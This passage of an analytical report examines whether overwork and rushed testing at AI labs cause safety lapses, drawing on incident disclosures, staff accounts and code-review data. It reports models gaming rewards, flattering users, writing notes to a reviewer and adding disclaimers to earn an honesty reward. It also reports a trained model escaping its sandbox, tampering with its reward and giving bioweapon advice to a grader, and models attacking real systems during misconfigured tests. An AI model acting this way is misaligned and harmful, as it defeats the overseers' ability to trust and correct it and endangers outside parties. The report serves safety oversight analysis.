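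Frequent false alarms could be enough to make reviewers dismiss correct flags. Suppose a reviewer receives 50 flags and only five are correct. If she dismisses all 50 after a quick glance, she will be right 45 times, and the five flawed environments may not cause visible trouble for months. Anthropic plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more with environment owners to make flags more precise, which suggests that false alarms were part of the problem. A reviewer may also lack the owner's knowledge of what an honest solution looks like, or the owner may be keen to get the environment back into use. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to compare the share of correct flags that reviewers dismissed in busy and quiet weeks.

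Some flawed environments would have got through no matter how many people were judging flags, because the software never flagged them. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the component detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe problem.

Staff still caught serious problems during this period, including subtle ones, despite any strain on the review system. In February they noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

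Anthropic then tested how much harm flawed environments can do. It trained a model on 80 real environments known to be open to reward hacking, then placed it in simulations, some based on recent security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly.

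The experiment makes it plausible that a model can become dangerous if reviewers let enough flawed training environments through, which is the last step in the overload argument. But Anthropic chose these environments because they were flawed, and ordinary training would mix them with far more sound ones. Anthropic suspects that the gaps in its checks contributed to its own incidents, and says that cheating in training was not the only cause.

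### Testing and reporting against the clock

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also says that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic warns that while schedules remain tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A model could then tamper with its own test to appear safe. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 had done this and thought the risk was low.

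This is good evidence that the people running evaluations were short of time, but not that they missed anything, since Anthropic doesn't identify any test result that was wrong because of the rush. In a smaller trade-off described in the same document, staff ran a check for hidden messages in the model's reasoning on an unfinished version of Opus 4.6, rather than the one Anthropic released, because the check took so many resources. Anthropic expected the results to be similar, since hidden messages would probably develop gradually and most of the RL training was already over. That is reasonable, although the smaller chain-of-thought error occurred mostly in the later part of training.

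Lack of time also affected Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. In a 24-minute review, the model criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, letting some evaluations in. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, these two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report with the review attached.

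### Safeguards that were missing outside the main product

Two other lapses at Anthropic happened in places that its usual safeguards did not cover. In the first, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude models and rate them to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so reviewers received no record of the unfiltered chats.

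Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors didn't screen people well enough to keep out someone who wanted to make such a weapon. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and authorised red-teaming had produced all but 62 of the rest. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

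Overload probably doesn't explain why this went on for 11 months, because logging was off and staff had no warnings to miss. The more likely reason seems to be that one group ran the platforms, vendors checked the people, and apparently nobody had the job of confirming that the filters were on. A busier company may be more likely to leave such a job unassigned, but Anthropic has given no evidence that workload was the cause here. Anthropic admits that its February 2026 Risk Report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks other gaps like this one are more likely to exist.

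The second lapse involved an outside company that ran hacking tests on Anthropic's models. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had reached real computer systems during these tests. Each model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the testing company had misconfigured the environment and left it online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. An unreleased research model attacked other outside systems.

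Anthropic accepts that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Its wider security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". When two organisations share responsibility for a sandbox, each can easily assume the other has checked it.

Finding a fault like this afterwards takes much more work than preventing it, as Anthropic's search for further cases shows. The company first reviewed 141,006 runs. US congressman Greg Casar was not satisfied with its account, and his office sent a follow-up letter asking which models and dates those runs covered and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic didn't discover a fourth incident until August, although it had happened in January, when an early version of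 Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems through the same partner's tests. The full search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which software picked out 9.2 million for closer review.

Random sampling would have been almost useless for finding attacks. If ten of the 481 million transcripts contained one, a random sample of a million would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before the first test would have revealed the open connection within seconds.

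### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Staff had time to discuss the decision that led to OpenAI's best-known release error. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

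OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

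Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model at length felt its behaviour was "slightly off". They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, and has since called this "the wrong call".

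The decision-makers considered the warning and overruled it, so neither too many alerts nor too little time explains their decision. The warning may have been so vague because knowledge of the problem was divided among staff. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become a test that a model had to pass before release. A sycophancy score would have given the decision-makers a number to weigh against the model's other results. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions.

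### The causes that labs name

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice. Ghaffary and Anderson report in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that a release of the company's coding tool included about 512,000 lines of internal source code. Anthropic attributed the code leak to "human error" in packaging the release and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that thousands of Anthropic's internal files, including a draft announcement of the Mythos model, were publicly accessible.

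The labs' own explanations for all of these cases fall into rough groups:

| Case | Cause the lab names | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of RL environments | Anthropic produced them faster than it could check them | Volume |
| Testing of Opus 4.6 | Staff debugged the tests in a hurry | Time pressure, with no known lapse |
| Contractor chats without filters | A misused setting on a platform left out of the risk assessment | Unclear ownership |
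| Outside hacking tests | A partner's misconfiguration and a single layer of defence | Simple error and unclear ownership |
| Anthropic's exposed chains of thought | Misconfigurations in messy code | Simple error |
| Claude Code leak | Human error in packaging | Simple error |
| GPT-4o update | Favourable metrics outweighed testers' doubts | None of these; a judgement about priorities |

Neither company uses the phrase "unclear ownership", which is inferred from what each says it failed to check. The label "simple error" doesn't rule out overwork, because a packaging mistake attributed to "human error" could come from someone on a normal day or at the end of a 14-hour shift. Only one row describes a lab that knew it had more safety work than it could handle and also found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed hazards.

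Anthropic appears in six of the seven rows, but this is weak evidence about which lab makes more mistakes. If one lab finds 20 errors and publishes 15, while another makes 40, finds 10 and publishes 2, the more careful lab will look much worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in Anthropic's August report, and was surprised only that Anthropic disclosed them. Even Anthropic's disclosures are incomplete. According to The Next Web, it withheld all details of one incident that the reviewing Claude model had rated among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned.

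Comparisons between labs can change quickly when one of them looks harder for its own errors. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for training on the chain of thought, it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later turned out to have made the same mistake.

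## What staff say about hours, testing time and safety

Labs rarely disclose how busy staff were when they made a mistake, but since 2024 a number of employees have described long weeks and hurried tests, mostly to reporters and often anonymously. They talk far more about exhaustion than about specific hazards that someone missed because of it.

### Reported working hours

The BBC reported on AI workers' hours on 10 August 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*. It spoke to current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's summary, some of those from OpenAI and Anthropic said major development pushes can last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. TechSpot doesn't say how many people said this or what jobs they held. Neither company responded to the BBC's request for comment.

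A 90-hour week is nearly 13 hours a day with no day off. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day left for everything else. It's possible to work such a week without losing sleep, but probably not many in a row.

TechSpot gives more detail about one former OpenAI technical employee, who worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. This person recalled "crisis meetings" and going in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". The weekend visits are better evidence of overload than the 70 hours. Long hours let a team handle more work, at least for a while, so a team is overloaded only if it still can't finish its work properly. Having to catch up at weekends may be a sign of that.

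In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported workweeks of 80 to 100 hours at leading AI companies. It quoted two researchers by name, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Josh Batson of Anthropic said that researchers were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said that everyone was working all the time, with no natural stopping point. Neither quotation includes the speaker's own hours.

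Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, published a more detailed and much warmer account, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). The company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there, and he wrote that almost everything breaks at that speed, including how people communicate and whom they report to. He came across perhaps half a dozen software libraries for jobs such as managing queues, because teams had each written their own. This is an everyday example of thin understanding, since a team that doesn't know a colleague has already solved its problem also won't hear about the faults that colleague found.

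French-Owen also worked on the first version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a small team built in seven weeks. He was up until 11 or midnight most nights and worked most weekends. He thought OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders assume, mainly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. But because he was building the product, his account is much less informative about how the people checking it coped with that schedule.

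At Google, failures seem to have caused long hours, rather than the reverse. Amin Shali, who left the company in May, told the BBC that it had moved processors and memory to AI projects, and that other teams had to deal with the disruption. Internal engineering systems failed more often, and engineers often had to work through the night. A lab that found the most errors in its busiest weeks would have to rule out the possibility that the errors caused the long hours before blaming the hours.

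Some Meta employees said managers moved them onto AI teams with little warning, which staff called being "drafted". A former employee said anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has reportedly softened this approach. Transfers add people to a busy team, but the newcomers don't yet know its systems or which warnings matter.

Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit in October 2025. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a memo that decisions would need fewer conversations and that each person would be "more load-bearing". A smaller team is less likely to lose information between people, but each person has more to do, and the team loses more knowledge when someone quits.

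Better AI tools haven't clearly reduced working hours. The BBC cited a UC Berkeley study that followed workers at a US technology company for eight months. AI sped up the work of those who used it, but they took on extra tasks and finished later in the day. Checking the AI's output also used up some of their time.

### Hours that people choose

Many of the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said they work long hours by choice, though the pace had worn them down. Sewak described having good ideas and not wanting to leave them unexplored. The labs' critics sometimes overlook this, and it matters because people who choose their hours can usually stop when they are too tired to think.

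People who choose long hours still get tired, though, and they don't always choose freely. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to the BBC described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Nathan Lambert, who trains the open Olmo models, suggests in Interconnects' *Burning out* that the best researchers choose long hours because they feel they will otherwise fall behind. Lambert also thinks a lot of the talk about extreme schedules is showing off, so some claims of 100-hour weeks may be exaggerated.

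It also matters who works the extra hours. Suppose the researchers who build training environments work 50% more hours because they enjoy the work, while the reviewers who check those environments keep their usual hours. If the extra hours are as productive as the others, each reviewer has 50% more environments to check and a third less time for each. The builders may not be tired, but they have overloaded the reviewers. Sewak's account of exploring new ideas in every free hour fits this pattern better than one of exhausted staff missing warnings.

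Lambert makes the most direct claim that exhaustion harms technical judgement, and describes losing "my ability to spot technical dead ends" as burnout deepens. Lambert also says that working too hard pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches. Spotting a hazard is a different task from spotting a dead end, but it also requires someone to stop and notice that something is off. The evidence is one person's impression of their own work, at a developer outside the frontier labs, and tired people may misjudge how tiredness affects them. The sleep experiments are much stronger evidence for the general effect.

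Lambert's remarks about complexity may be more useful, because they describe a problem that rest won't fix. Around the launch of ChatGPT, post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant) had two or perhaps three separate steps. Now teams merge and reorder many intermediate versions of a model. Work that one or two people used to manage requires several groups to coordinate, and each person has to keep track of more context. Even a well-rested reviewer working 40 hours a week might not know which version of a model had picked up a particular fault.

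### Shorter tests before release

Complaints about rushed testing bear more directly on safety than complaints about long hours, because they concern the checks themselves. The best known involves the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update to the same model. Members of OpenAI's safety team told the Washington Post they had felt pressured to rush tests designed to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Futurism's summary, the company squeezed the testing into a single week, and employees protested. One anonymous person said that "we basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

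OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that the team had enough time to complete the tests because it had done dry runs beforehand. But the schedule was squeezed, the member said, and staff agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

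These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result or ask whether it planned the right tests. The preparedness employee is probably the most reliable source of the three, since they defended the tests while admitting something that didn't help their case. None of the three identified a danger in GPT-4o that longer testing would have caught.

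About a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers "just days" to evaluate its latest models. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes someone familiar with the testing of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. This person called the hurry "reckless" and said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Someone who knew about that work said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

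The last detail is the most informative, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a certain hazard, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would find it 95% of the time in six months of testing, but only 11% of the time in a week. They would have to search much faster to have a good chance of finding it in a week.

OpenAI replied that they can. It had automated some of the tests, which let it shorten the testing period, and it said it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. In the calculation above, a tenfold gain in speed would raise the chance of finding the hazard in a week from 11% to about 68%, so the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test is. But automation speeds up the search for things testers already know how to look for, and they presumably spent part of GPT-4's two-month testing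 period working out what to ask. OpenAI's governance framework combines automated tests with expert judgement, which is harder to speed up.

There seem to be no comparable figures for how many days testers had in 2026, and the available evidence is less direct. Two OpenAI employees said executives had told them that tests must move as fast as possible, and Anthropic acknowledged debugging its tests of Opus 4.6 in a hurry. There is also some evidence that testing can still stop a launch. In the week that David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public, the company shelved the release of a model called Astra after it had failed internal safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Testers had enough time to find a serious problem, and leaders acted on it, but testers might not have had time to find a subtler one.

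### Strain among outside testers

Labs also rely on outside testers, who have to work to the same launch dates. One of the most important is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of its staff had taken leave for mental health reasons or had received professional counselling. *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean report on the article, says that four people familiar with the matter gave reasons including the intense testing before each new model and the distress of watching the technology spread and improve faster than staff had expected.

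Only the first of these is a workload problem. Hiring twice as many testers would halve the number of models each one has to examine, but it wouldn't make the results less frightening. A tester who is anxious about the findings may even work more carefully, at least for a time. Four sources are reasonable evidence that some staff were struggling, but they can't show what share of the institute was affected or whether any evaluation was worse as a result.

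Burnout among people who study AI's harms also predates the current pace of releases. *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022) describes how Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had regular breakdowns after two years at the company and took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, said burnout was becoming more common in such teams.

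A small rise in launches at each lab can overload a tester that serves several of them. Suppose three labs each send an outside institute four models a year, and the institute can test 20 a year. If models arrive at random, the queue formula from earlier gives an average time from request to result of 1/(20 − 12) years, or about six and a half weeks. If each lab sends six models instead, the institute receives 18 and the average rises to 1/(20 − 18) years, or six months. Each lab has added only two launches a year and may think it is asking for little. No lab is likely to wait six months for a result, so the institute would have to test each model less thoroughly or skip some.

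### What people say when they leave

Several people have left labs over safety, and their public statements concern priorities much more often than workload. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month because it was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT.

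Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped it, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly.

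Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X and that he was a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. His rank affects what he could have seen, though it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. He could judge his colleagues' mood and the reasons they gave for racing. He was less likely to know how many flagged environments were waiting for review, but his main charge doesn't depend on that. If staff understand a danger and carry on because of competitors, giving them more time would change little.

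Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing personally, said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both describe a technically hard problem. Marks added that more senior employees are more worried, so the general warning doesn't seem to be confined to junior staff. The posts are also decent evidence that at least some senior people at Anthropic feel able to criticise the industry publicly under their own names.

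David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more directly relevant to overload. He helped write the company's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). If those launches were spread evenly over his three and a half years there, he had one every three and a half months. Few other people would have seen the combined safety evidence for so many launches.

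In his essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that he perhaps should have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). This is almost exactly Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, with launches leaving little time for improvement. Robinson is saying that the pace kept staff from redesigning the safety process, but the passages that Bot Mutiny and Constantin quote don't link it to an overlooked fault in any of the 12 reports.

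He also complained that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing. More hours wouldn't supply that experience, although hiring might. He described his former colleagues as smart people who work hard and try to make good choices, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for what he saw.

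Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also listed improvements to security, monitoring and outside evaluation. Pusateri answered the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but not the charge about how little time staff had between launches.

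### The researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the dispute over this is mainly about whether staff can speak freely. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on keeping models' chains of thought readable and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

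OpenAI said it had investigated and found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

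In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni are more specific about what each of them did. Korbak says he followed the policies on outside contacts as they stood. Balesni says he talked to board members and top executives about his work with other companies, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department didn't remove it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

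OpenAI says its rules were clear, but the letter says that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If the letter is right, the company was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators when the investigators were already there. Writing rules this late is a sign of limited organisational capacity, even if no individual is overworked. Only the policies and their dates could settle the disagreement, and OpenAI hasn't published them.

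In the letter, the three also write that until the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and OpenAI encouraged them to consult outside experts. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, although they do have a reason to exaggerate the change. Their description seems to conflict with an open letter from June 2024, in which current and former OpenAI employees complained of a culture of retaliation. The company may have improved in between, or different teams may have had different experiences.

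The safety staff who protested about the GPT-4o schedule and the two employees who later emailed executives about monitoring all delivered their warnings. In both cases, they said the obstacle was what leaders decided to do next.

The dismissals could still make safety lapses more likely in two ways. First, Korbak had been working on why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and whoever takes over has to learn what he knew. Second, staff who can't tell which conversations might get them fired may keep quiet about worries they aren't sure of, and early signs of trouble are often unclear. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because complaints could also fall if staff had less to complain about.

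### Petitions, surveys and grades

No representative survey of workload among the labs' staff seems to be public, so individual testimony matters more than it otherwise would. The nearest substitutes are petitions. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development, and Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. The signers are too numerous to dismiss as a few malcontents, but a petition counts only people who agree with it, and someone can want the industry to slow down without being short of time at work.

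Nolan also cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The respondents were machine learning researchers in general, and they were asked about the future rather than their jobs. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees wasn't about workload either; the company used it to judge its models' abilities.

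Without a proper survey, it is easy to overestimate how common a complaint is. If a fifth of a lab's staff feel too rushed to do their work properly, and they are ten times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter, about 71% of the people the reporter hears from will say they are rushed. Reporters add to the effect because a tester who had enough time is less newsworthy. The Washington Post did quote someone who thought the testing time was sufficient, but the article was about people who thought it was too short.

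Repeated reporting can also make one witness look like several. Windows Central's article on the 2025 tests repeats the remark about the GPT-4o launch party from the year before, so someone who reads both stories might count two failures and two sources where there was one of each. But some sources may understate the problem, since current employees have a lot to lose and the most overworked may not have time to talk to anyone.

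Anonymous accounts can still be useful evidence, since reporters usually know who their sources are and the risk of dismissal is a good reason to stay unnamed. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source ran the tests or heard about them from someone who did. Robinson, Batson and French-Owen spoke under their own names, so their roles are easy to identify, but none of them has publicly described reviewing a particular warning with too little time.

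The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the companies. For the 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, the institute gathered public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel then gave letter grades in several areas, including governance and accountability. One consideration was whether companies publish their whistleblowing policies, and in the summer of 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy in full. A published policy doesn't show what happens when somebody uses it. The newest edition, from summer 2026, recommends ending OpenAI leaders' power to override their safety advisers. A panel can find such a power in a company's documents, but it would learn of a reviewer's backlog only if the company chose to report it.

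## Measurements of staffing, code volume and review

Headcounts and code records don't depend on who is willing to talk to a reporter, so they avoid the main bias in staff accounts. They suggest that the amount each person could be asked to check has risen steeply, at least at Anthropic. They provide much less evidence of how much of it people still check themselves.

### Headcount and safety staff

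Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's share filing. On average, its headcount doubled about every eight and a half months. If growth was steady and nobody left, half of the staff in September 2026 had joined within that time. New staff add capacity, but they don't yet know what other teams have seen, so growth this fast could reduce overload and still leave gaps in what staff understand.

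The growth figures that French-Owen gave for OpenAI date from 2025 and are a poor guide to the company's size now.

Customers' use of Anthropic's models has probably grown faster than the company's staff. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Revenue is a crude measure of use because prices change, and most employees don't monitor customers. Still, a nearly fivefold rise makes it unlikely that hiring alone kept up with the activity that needs monitoring.

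Far fewer people work specifically on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. She based this on what she called a rough estimate of the companies' staffing.

Estimates like this depend on which roles count as safety work. Suppose a lab has 100 people with safety in their job titles and 900 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time checking environments, sandboxes and alerts. The engineers do as much safety work as 90 full-time staff, so a count of job titles would miss almost half of the total. The count could also overstate how many people handle daily checks, since a safety researcher who studies future models may never review a current alert. A low share of safety staff is reasonable evidence of a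 lab's priorities, but you would also need to know how much work those staff receive to tell whether they are overloaded.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025.

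If engineers merge eight times as much code and spend the same time on review, each line gets an eighth of the review time. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer merged 100 lines a day and a colleague spent an hour reviewing them, or 36 seconds a line. If the engineer now merges 800 lines and the colleague still spends an hour, each line gets 4.5 seconds. Engineers who no longer type code have more time to review it, but even if they moved four hours a day from writing to reviewing, each line would get only 22.5 seconds. At 36 seconds a line, a colleague with one hour could review only 100 of the 800 lines, and software would have to approve the other 700 without them.

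Hiring more engineers doesn't reduce the amount of code each one has to review, because each new engineer also produces eight times as much code. To reduce it, a lab would have to hire people who mostly review.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, and the company thinks even that is somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the extra code that researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

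For reviewers, though, volume may be the more relevant measure, because a low-value change can take as long to read as an important one.

Anthropic also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. That is evidence of overload, but it needn't be dangerous if every change waits until someone has read it properly. The danger is that reviewers skim to keep the queue moving and miss faults. Anthropic doesn't say what share of changes people read or how long they spend on each.

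### What happened to review at another company

The best public evidence on how reviewers cope is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged.

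| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company was also growing, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Because the changes were also longer, each reviewer may have faced about three and a half times as many lines.

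The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

He and colleagues conclude that demand for review outgrew the company's capacity. But the company also chose to let software approve some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review came from a deliberate change in standards. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The company isn't a frontier lab, and its developers had unlimited use of its AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place for AI to raise output.

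The developers' working time changed less. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

In the eight-month study that the BBC cited, work also spread into what had been downtime, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks*. In the queueing model, spare time lets a reviewer catch up after a burst of flags. A team that fills that time with new tasks may look more productive in an ordinary week but cope much worse when a burst comes.

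### Why stable revert rates say little about safety

The developers in He and colleagues' study doubled their output, but the share of changes later reverted (undone) did not rise. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weak evidence about safety, because people revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it rather than repair it.

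Rare faults would barely affect the revert rate even if staff found every one. Suppose engineers merge 10,000 changes a month and normally revert 200, and one change a month contains a serious safety fault. If overload tripled the number of such faults, engineers would revert two more changes a month, but the monthly total typically varies by about 14 through chance alone.

Hidden faults may not affect the revert rate. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for 11 months without causing a crash or an error message, and the reward code that could read the chain of thought kept working through several models. The revert rate can even improve when staff are too busy to investigate, because they find fewer faults to undo.

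He and colleagues warn that counts of reverts and follow-up fixes leave out incidents and long-term maintenance problems, and that developers may have used AI mainly for safer changes. Even if the fault rate stays steady, the number of faults doubles when output doubles.

A lab could learn more by having experts thoroughly re-examine a random sample of approved changes and comparing the faults in those approved during busy weeks with the faults in those approved during quiet weeks.

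### How fast the models are changing

Evaluators face a related problem because the models they test are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. For the assessment, METR spent 11 weeks working at the company, where it saw internal data and interviewed about 15 staff.

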